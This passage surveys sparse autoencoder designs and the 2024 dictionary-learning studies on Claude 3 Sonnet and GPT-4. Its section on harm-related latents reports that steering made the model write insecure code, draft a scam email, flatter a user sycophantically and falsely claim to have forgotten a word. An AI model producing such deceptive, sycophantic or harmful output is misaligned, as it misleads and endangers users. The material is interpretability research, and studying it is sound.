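L1 training evidently produces worse directions as well as low values, so correcting the values alone is not enough. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the directions of a trained SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their gated SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept each token's set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with L1, the values rose on average, as the formula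 predicts, and the reconstructions improved, but they were still worse than those from an SAE trained without the penalty.

### Gated SAEs: separating whether from how much

The ReLU encoder adds a second source of underestimation because its bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. If interference reaches 0.3, a bias of −0.3 removes it but also lowers a true reading of 2 to 1.7.

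Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the two decisions. For each latent, their Gated SAE computes

f = 1[π_gate > 0] · ReLU(π_mag)

where π_gate and π_mag are two separate readings of the activation. The bracket equals 1 if the gate reading is positive and 0 otherwise. Two full encoders would add 50 per cent to the parameter count, so both readings use the same direction and differ only in scale and bias.

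The gate is hard to train, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and passes back no gradient. The loss gets around this with three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π_gate) + ‖x − x̂_frozen‖²

The second term applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate readings but not to the magnitudes. By itself, it would push every gate shut. The third term prevents this by requiring the gate readings to reconstruct the activation too, using a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate readings still shrink, but the SAE uses them only to decide whether each feature is active. Because the copy is frozen, their low values cannot distort the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy reduced performance.

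The extra term raises the compute for each training step by half, so the group compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs that had 50 per cent more latents. They tested both on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs reconstructed better at any given L0, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same loss. The gain in interpretability was less clear. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from judged whether it was interpretable, scoring 0 for no, 1 for maybe and 2 for yes. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

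### TopK SAEs and the dead-latent loss

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, dropped the penalty altogether. They adopted an activation function that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With readings of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and k = 2, the latents become 5, 4, 0 and 0. The main training loss is just the squared error, so nothing pushes the surviving values down. Dictionaries are also easier to compare, because the researcher sets L0 directly instead of training with several values of λ to get the desired sparsity. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal L0 and about as well as Gated.

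Dead latents were a serious problem at large widths. Without countermeasures, the group saw up to 90 per cent of latents die. They made each latent's encoder weights point along its decoder direction at the start of training, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK:

1. They flagged every latent that had not fired in the last 10 million tokens or so.
2. They computed the main reconstruction's error, e = x − x̂.
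3. They took the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and used them to build an estimate ê of that error.
4. They added ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with a weight of 1/32.

The dead latents therefore train on the part of the input that the live ones failed to reconstruct. Ghost gradients served the same purpose, but AuxK needs no exponential function. AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the compute. In the group's largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7 per cent were dead.

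TopK dictionaries are tuned to the k used in training. Keeping more latents at test time reduced the error slightly just past k, then made it much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k, with a weight of one-eighth, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at k.

### JumpReLU SAEs: a learned threshold

Three months after the Gated SAE, much of the same group published a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced ReLU with a function that has a separate threshold θ for each latent:

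JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 silences the interference and leaves the true reading at 2. A Gated SAE with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to this. The new part is the loss, which penalises the number of active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents above zero. With x = 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.4 for a reading of 2 and 0.44 for a reading of 1.8, so shrinking the reading no longer lowers the loss. Dropping the latent would raise the loss to 4. In this one-latent case, keeping a reading z gives a loss of λ and dropping it gives a loss of z², so the best threshold is √λ, or about 0.63.

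Training has to find such thresholds for thousands of latents at once, and the gradient gives no help. Moving θ slightly changes nothing for a given token unless the token's reading happens to lie right at the threshold. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly. Raising θ drops the readings just above it, which saves λ for each but makes the reconstruction worse. The slope of the average loss is

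(E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of readings at the threshold and I measures how much the squared error grows when the latent drops out. If borderline readings are worth less than λ on average, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold.

The group estimates this slope from the readings in a narrow window around θ. They use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step function's useless true slope with an artificial one that is non-zero only inside the window. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates, and one that is too wide gives biased ones. They used a width of 0.001, with activations scaled so that their average square was 1.

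"Jumping Ahead" compares JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, each trained on 8 billion tokens, at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations as well as or slightly better than TopK, and consistently better than Gated. Five raters gave 405 judgements and found latents of all three types similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than Gated that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

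### BatchTopK: sharing the budget

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much information the token's activation contains. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and suggested constraining the average number instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n tokens, so a single token can use more or fewer than k latents.

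Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, the first with readings 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the second with 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 2 from the second.

A token's latents would then depend on which other tokens are in its batch, which makes them unsuitable for interpretation. After training, the group therefore replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest value kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all its latents.

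In the BatchTopK dictionaries, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens each text was among the tokens that activated the fewest. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower squared error than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16. The study did not test interpretability.

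BatchTopK with AuxK is still a common baseline. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with 65,536 latents and an average of 128 active.

### Feature absorption

All these designs aim for a better reconstruction from a given number of active latents. But a dictionary can improve on that measure while its latents become less trustworthy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this using a simple task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word.

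The benchmark gives the model a word followed by "has the first letter:", after up to ten solved examples. A linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, finds the direction that represents each letter. Researchers can then look for latents that appear to track the same letter and measure their precision and recall. In Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, both varied widely, and no SAE matched the probe. Some latents that appeared to track words starting with S failed to fire on particular S words. On those words, a more specific latent carried the first-letter information, and the model's answer depended on that latent. Chanin's group called this feature absorption.

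The training objective rewards absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along a direction p and "snake" along a direction c, at right angles to p and both of length 1. The token "snake" has the activation p + c, while other S words have p alone. Two dictionaries reconstruct both cases perfectly:

| | Directions | Active on "snake" | L1 on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | p and c | both latents, at 1 each | 2 |
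| Absorbed | p and (p + c)/√2 | one latent, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 penalty and a lower L0. With TopK, it frees one of the k active slots for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. An ordinary linear encoder can produce the activations this dictionary needs. If the S latent's encoder direction is p − c, its activation is 1 on other S words and 0 on "snake". If the snake latent's encoder direction is √2·c, its activation is 0 on other S words and 1.41 on "snake".

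Absorption works here because "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". If it sometimes did, the combined latent would wrongly add the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Absorption is therefore most likely where one concept implies another, as "comma" implies "punctuation mark". Someone who labeled the S latent using only the passages where it fires would not see the exceptions.

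Later studies measure the fault with explicit cut-offs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption if all the letter's main latents have activations below 10⁻⁸ and a single other latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction. That latent's direction must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's. A separate measure of partial absorption covers cases where the main latents fire too weakly. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same letters to detect feature splitting, and counts a letter as split if adding another latent to the classifier raises its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

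Chanin and colleagues found that tuning the SAE's settings could reduce absorption but not eliminate it.

### Nested dictionaries

If the loss rewards absorption, one remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. They chose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and required the first m latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves at every size:

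L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the sizes m

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the snake latent is not. If the S latent stays silent on "snake", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires at 1, the error is only 1. The absorbed solution, which was free before, now has a cost. Early latents tend to become general and later ones specific.

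The group tested this on artificial data in which each child feature appeared only alongside its parent. A standard SAE with exactly as many latents as true features showed absorption, meaning that the parent's latent did not activate when a child feature was active. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this. The group then tested the design on a four-layer model trained on children's stories and on Gemma-2-2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design substantially reduces absorption and splitting on Gemma-2-2B while keeping reconstruction competitive, but does not fully eliminate either problem.

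### Hedging and a budget set too low

A narrow dictionary has a different problem with concepts that occur together. Suppose concepts a and b have directions of length 1 at right angles, and b appears on half the tokens that contain a and never elsewhere. If the dictionary has only one latent for the pair, the direction that minimises the average squared error is tilted 32 degrees from a towards b. The average error is then 0.19, compared with 0.5 if the latent pointed exactly at a, because the error would be 1 on every token that also contains b. Researchers call this blending of two concepts in one latent "hedging".

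Absorption can occur only when the SAE has a latent for the specific concept, whereas hedging occurs because that latent is missing. Adding latents can fix hedging, but it also creates more opportunities for absorption. Nested training is subject to both problems at once because its smallest dictionaries are narrow by design. By the same reasoning, general latents in a Matryoshka SAE should partly represent the more specific concepts that most often accompany them, although the losses at larger sizes work against this.

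Setting L0 too low has a similar effect even when there are enough latents. For example, an SAE might have two latents for concepts a and b, but be allowed to fire only one on each token. The correct dictionary, a and b, has a squared error of 1 whenever both concepts are present. A dictionary made of a and (a + b)/√2 has no error, so comparing the two by reconstruction at equal L0 would favor the wrong one.

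This undermines the comparisons used to support the 2024 designs, most of which rank SAEs this way. Wang and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso among others, caution that better reconstruction may not produce better semantic features. They sampled 1,000 latents from a BatchTopK dictionary and checked whether the examples that most strongly activated each one shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. Only 17.2 per cent passed. The figure was 34.8 per cent for an SAE with the same width and sparsity budget that they trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

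### Masking the training text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, also kept the SAE design and changed its training data. They replaced each token of the training text with "..." with a probability of 0.3, ran the altered text through the language model, and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They reasoned that masking disturbs the context and breaks up concepts that usually occur together, which makes merging them less advantageous for the SAE.

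They trained Matryoshka SAEs with the BatchTopK rule and 4,096 latents. In their absorption scores, 100 means no full absorption:

| Model | Training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M | masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | standard | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

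Masking made the score worse for Gemma at L0 = 80 and slightly worse at 160, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent. The clearest gains were at L0 = 20, where absorption was most common, but even there, doubling L0 to 40 helped more than masking in both models. At L0 = 20, masking also improved classifiers trained on the latents by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma on unfamiliar kinds of data. These classifiers still did worse than ones trained on the model's own activations.

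It isn't clear why masking should help with first letters, because "snake" starts with S in every context, masked or not, so the two concepts remain inseparable. The rationale fits concepts that only tend to appear together better than it fits the spelling task used to measure the gain. More masking also wasn't always better. At a masking probability of 0.5, Pythia's absorption score at L0 = 20 rose to 89.6, while explained variance fell from 72.2 per cent without masking to 69.5.

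### What too low and too high look like

When L0 is too low, reconstruction error is high, and general latents fail to activate on some inputs that fit their labels because more specific latents have absorbed those cases. The labels can still look excellent. Gao and colleagues described latents with simple token patterns, such as a short phrase with a gap in it, and found that this worked best for dictionaries with many latents and few active at a time. But a latent that is easy to describe may not be meaningful, as with the single-token latents in Bricken's shuffled transformer.

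When L0 is too high, reconstructions are good but individual latents mean less. In the same study's most extreme case, k was 512 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and many latents fired on a large share of tokens. With nearly as many active latents as dimensions, a dictionary can rebuild almost any vector without finding structure in it. A very sparse SAE can fail in the same way if its dictionary is wide enough. Gao's group noted that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a latent for each one.

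Between these extremes, the best k depends on the test. To see whether dictionaries contained concepts people would expect, the group ran 61 classification tasks, using the single best latent for each. Scores rose with k and then fell. They also ablated latents one at a time and measured how widely each affected the model's output. Larger k gave more focused effects, until the trend reversed at 512. The token-pattern test, by contrast, favours a small k.

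On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in one comparison and 50 to 100 in another. Most published choices of L0 are in or near these ranges, including the 16 to 64 that Bussmann and colleagues tried and the 128 in Wang's study.

Researchers don't have to commit to one L0 before training. In Gao's tests, training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards was sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed how to train a JumpReLU SAE toward a chosen L0 by replacing its sparsity term with λ(‖f‖₀/L0_target − 1)². Both methods make L0 easier to control, but researchers still need a way to choose the target. First letters provide only 26 concepts, all determined by the spelling of a single word, and the L0 that suits them may be wrong for a concept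 that depends on a whole paragraph.

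## Reaching production models: Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2024

In early 2024 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on the large models that people used every day. Bricken's group had studied a one-layer transformer, and the models in the other published work had a few billion parameters at most. Anthropic described two reasons for doubt when it announced its results that May. Large models need heavy parallel computation, which was an engineering problem. They also behave differently from small models, so the method might have failed regardless of computing power.

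Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model, on 21 May 2024. OpenAI followed in June with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose this site for three reasons. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They thought the middle of a model was likely to contain abstract concepts. They also suspected that large models compute a single feature across several layers, which they called cross-layer superposition. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of them compute together should appear there in full.

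The training text resembled the data used to pretrain Claude 3 Sonnet. It included no images and none of the conversations between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. All three dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, but they differed greatly in how many latents were alive:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
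|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The third dictionary was 8 times as wide as the second but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. Almost 22 million of its latents took up memory and computation without firing once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these may still have been useful, because a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not fire in that sample. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless treated the dead latents as a fault of the training procedure and expected better procedures to reduce their number.

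### Dividing compute between width and training time

Anthropic's researchers did not have enough compute to try many settings at full size, so they borrowed a method from language-model training. They measured how the loss changed over many small runs and extrapolated. For a fixed activation size, the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width times its number of training steps, so on a fixed compute budget, a wider SAE gets fewer steps.

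The group varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and recorded the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. This loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster, although the researchers warned that this could change at larger budgets. The best learning rate fell as the budget grew, and they extrapolated that trend as well. They used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent dictionary.

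These laws predict the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty, so Templeton and colleagues could use them to lower the loss efficiently. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure to minimise.

### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent in the widest dictionary fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Three others respond to neuroscience, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Claude 3 Opus graded the labels of these four latents in the test described earlier, using about 1,000 activations of each. The group had picked them because they were easy to interpret, so they were not a representative sample.

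As a basic sensitivity test, the researchers fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent for each version.

In automated interpretation by Claude 3 Opus, 100 randomly chosen latents from the smallest dictionary scored significantly higher on average than 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. The latents were also not just copies of neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. A correlation of 0.3 is well above what unrelated quantities would show in a large sample, so the latents and neurons share some information.

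Some latents respond to more than particular words. The programming-error latent described earlier fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another latent fires on the name of any function that performs addition. It also fires on the name "bar" if the function "bar" calls another function that adds its inputs, but not if that other function multiplies them. When the researchers held this latent at five times its maximum activation and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

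### The Golden Gate experiment

The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet by applying the edit described earlier at every token. When they set the Golden Gate latent to 10 times its maximum activation, the model stopped describing itself as an AI without a body. It replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form, and it mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a model steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude.

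Interesting effects usually required values outside the range seen in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, whereas a real mention of the bridge would activate several related latents together. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

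They also compared latents with a simpler way of finding a steering direction. For each of seven concepts, they took the one or two example prompts that had been enough to find the latent, along with contrasting prompts, and subtracted the average activation on the contrasting prompts from the average on the examples. The resulting direction steered the model about as well as the latent for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the latent worked. The comparison is weak because anyone who wanted a good steering direction would use more than one or two examples. The group acknowledged this and said the simpler method might do as well or better with more data. It expected dictionaries to keep the advantage of finding directions nobody had thought to look for.

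### Following a chain of inference

The researchers also tested which latents the model relies on when it reasons in steps. They asked it for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model has to get from the player to his team or city, and from there to California. The researchers removed active latents one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's next most likely capital. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

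The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th, so looking only at the most active latents would have missed them. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

Removing latents one by one is slow, because each removal requires another run of the model. Attribution estimates all the effects at once:

attribution of latent i = f_i · (d_i · g)

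where g is the gradient of the score difference with respect to the activation. It shows how fast the difference would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. Over this prompt and a simpler one about a man who wants to be alone, attribution had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects. The correlation for activation strength was 0.12.

When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles hardly did. This is consistent with the latents taking part in the inference instead of just marking the topic. But the authors called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method found only latents for words in the prompt or the answer. They suspected that the reasoning in those cases took place before or after the middle layer.

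### Latents related to harm

Anthropic had hoped from the start that interpretability would help make models safer, and the team searched for latents connected with dangerous behaviour. It found latents for security flaws and backdoors in code, racist language, flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Many of them influenced what the model did:

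- With the latent for unsafe code at 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a C program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Unsteered, it wrote the program correctly.
- With the scam-email latent at 10 times its maximum, it drafted a request for a million dollars that it would normally have refused to write.
- With a latent for sycophantic praise at 5 times its maximum, it praised a user as a genius for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally it pointed out that the saying was old.

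One experiment instead made the model more truthful. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. A latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers held that latent at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not really forget it. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The experiment used a single prompt, chosen because it reliably produced a false answer.

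Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading too much into these results. Training text contains many stories about liars and killer robots, so it would be surprising if the model had no representation of them. A latent for deception may fire when the model processes text about a lie, so its existence doesn't show that the model lies. They made the same point about questions such as "How do you feel?", which activated latents for ghosts, entrapment and threatening AI. The model might use a latent for harmful AI merely to explain that it was trained to be harmless. They thought it more informative to ask when such latents fire than whether they exist, and they acknowledged that the study hadn't shown the latents to be useful for safety.

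### Does the name fit only the strongest activations?

Researchers named the latents mainly from the text that activated them most. Critics soon objected that such a name can be inaccurate for most of what a latent does. Most activations of the Golden Gate latent are weak, and Claude 3 Opus rated passages with weaker activations as less related to the bridge, often as unrelated. Steering at 10 times the latent's maximum activation doesn't test the name at these lower strengths either. If later layers use the weak activations, someone who reads "Golden Gate Bridge" on a list of active latents may misunderstand what the model is computing.

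Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that it is encouraging that the label fits the largest activations best, because those affect the model's behaviour most. Setting weak activations to zero could also make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. Weak activations were often still loosely related to the label, such as those on other landmarks in San Francisco. The researchers listed several possible causes of the poorer fit, including interference between directions, limits of the SAE, a slightly wrong label, and activation strength representing the model's confidence.

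Focusing on a single latent's largest activations is reasonable, since removing a larger value changes the model's activation more. But activation strength doesn't reliably show which latents matter most. In the Kobe Bryant experiment, some of the most important latents ranked far down the list by activation strength, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed them.

The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported mixed evidence on how interpretable the latents are. They found that TopK helps by removing small activations. In GPT-2 small, the token patterns they used to explain TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as many of the true activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. But many of the random activations they inspected, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept.

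They pointed out that a label can also be too broad. One earlier scoring method gave a high score to the explanation "stop" for a unit that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The method rewarded the explanation for covering every case where the unit fired and barely penalised it for covering other uses of "stop". This mistake gets worse in wider dictionaries, because their latents are more specific.

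### How common a concept must be

Wider dictionaries did contain finer distinctions. The smallest of Anthropic's three had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the widest had eleven. They also contained new subjects, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, Templeton and colleagues proceeded as follows:

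1. They gave the model a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. They took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token.
3. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each latent fires on.
4. A person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and counted how often each concept's name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, but rare ones did not. In all four categories, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is about one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about one per 12 million for the largest. When they rescaled the frequencies by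 the number of live latents, the curves showing the chance of having a latent at each frequency were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

The number of live latents therefore predicts a dictionary's coverage better than its width does. By this rule, the 34-million-latent dictionary would have covered concepts almost three times rarer if all its latents had been alive.

The study could not tell whether rare concepts were missing because the SAE saw too few examples of them or because Claude 3 Sonnet had learned them less well. The SAE and Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on nearly the same mix of text, so a concept that was rare in one training set was rare in the other. The concept counts were also imperfect, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

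Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many areas, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their widest dictionary. The reconstruction might still contain information about the others, because several latents can represent a concept together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Someone searching the labels for a concept that has no latent of its own will therefore find nothing, even if the dictionary can still represent the concept.

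### A dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, late enough to contain many features but before the layers that specialise in predicting the next token. The dictionary was too large for one GPU, so they split it into 512 parts. They also wrote code that skips most of the arithmetic for inactive latents.

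Only 7 per cent of the GPT-4 autoencoder's latents were dead. That left about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's widest dictionary, which was about twice as wide. This is the clearest evidence that the many dead latents in Claude's dictionary came from the training method and not from the size of the model. Some of the GPT-4 latents that the researchers examined respond to one concept in several languages, and others respond to technical ideas such as rings in algebra.

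The two laboratories disagreed about how long to train. Gao's group also found that reconstruction error fell as a power law when it used compute as efficiently as possible, but it considered this an arguably unprincipled way to train an SAE. Getting the lowest loss for a given amount of compute makes sense for a language model, because users want its predictions, but an SAE's reconstructions are only a means of obtaining good latents. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents. The group therefore also trained dictionaries until they stopped improving.

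For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary eight times as wide needs about 3.9 times the tokens and about 31 times the compute. The trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training examples. The 16-million-latent dictionary never reached this point because the group ran out of compute.

### Width and sparsity in one formula

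For the dictionaries they trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error as a function of the width n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation, so the explained variance is 1 − L. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, in proportion to n raised to the power −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k). The second term does not depend on width at all. It is a floor that widening cannot lower.

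Putting numbers into the formula shows how the two choices trade off:

| Active latents (k) | Error at 1 million latents | Error at 16 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

These figures are predictions from the fit, not measurements. At k = 32, making the dictionary 16 times wider reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.30. Keeping the original width and allowing four times as many active latents instead reduces it to 0.28. Width also helps more when k is larger. Doubling the width removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error at k = 32 and 14 per cent at k = 128. But at 16 million latents and k = 128, the irreducible floor makes up three-quarters of the remaining error.

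The error floor surprised the group because a wide enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggested that part of each activation might be noise with no structure for a dictionary to learn. In a test on random noise, widening the dictionary reduced the error very slowly, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that GPT-4's leftover error is noise. The formula stops working as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

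O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar behaviour at a far smaller scale. They trained TopK SAEs on an OpenAI model's embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer-science papers. Error fell as a power law in width, with exponents that rose with k from 0.12 to 0.18. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 at k = 16 and 0.22 at k = 128. The agreement is only approximate, because O'Neill and colleagues' power law has no floor term. Their widest dictionaries had only nine times as many latents as the embeddings had dimensions. The results still suggest that the pattern is not peculiar to GPT-4.

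Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and each increase in width reduced the error by less. A dictionary width that is adequate for one model will therefore be too small for a larger successor at the same sparsity, and closing the gap will take a large increase in width.

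### What GPT-4 loses

The group also ran GPT-4 with its activations replaced by the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions. The dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered, the usual measure. Gao and colleagues thought this figure made the dictionary look better than it was, because the measure is so lenient for the residual stream.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposed measuring the damage from replacing a model's activations with reconstructions by the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text equally badly. For GPT-4, this was 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain it. Late in training, large amounts of additional compute reduce the loss only slightly, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

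This result limits what researchers can conclude from a list of active latents. The reconstruction preserves enough information for a competent language model but not enough to match GPT-4, so the latents cannot explain abilities that depend on the missing information. The single figure is not enough to identify those abilities.

### How complete the dictionaries are

Neither laboratory could say what fraction of its model's features it had found, because it had no full list to check against and no estimate of how many there were. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and were not sure that "all the features" was the right way to frame the question. Each dictionary covered a single layer, so even a perfect one would describe features only as far as the model had computed them by that layer. OpenAI's group had trained on passages of 64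 tokens, which it thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Under the frequency rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many as Anthropic's widest dictionary had. Training the larger dictionary would take about 7,000 times (85 squared) as much compute if the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues reasoned. It would take about 1,500 times as much with the slower growth in tokens that OpenAI measured. Both estimates are for one layer and assume that the share of dead latents stays the same.

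Anthropic's team concluded that finding every feature in every layer with its current method would take far more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. Both groups suggested using a mixture of experts to reduce the compute needed for wider dictionaries. In this design, the SAE consists of many parts, and only a few run on each token.

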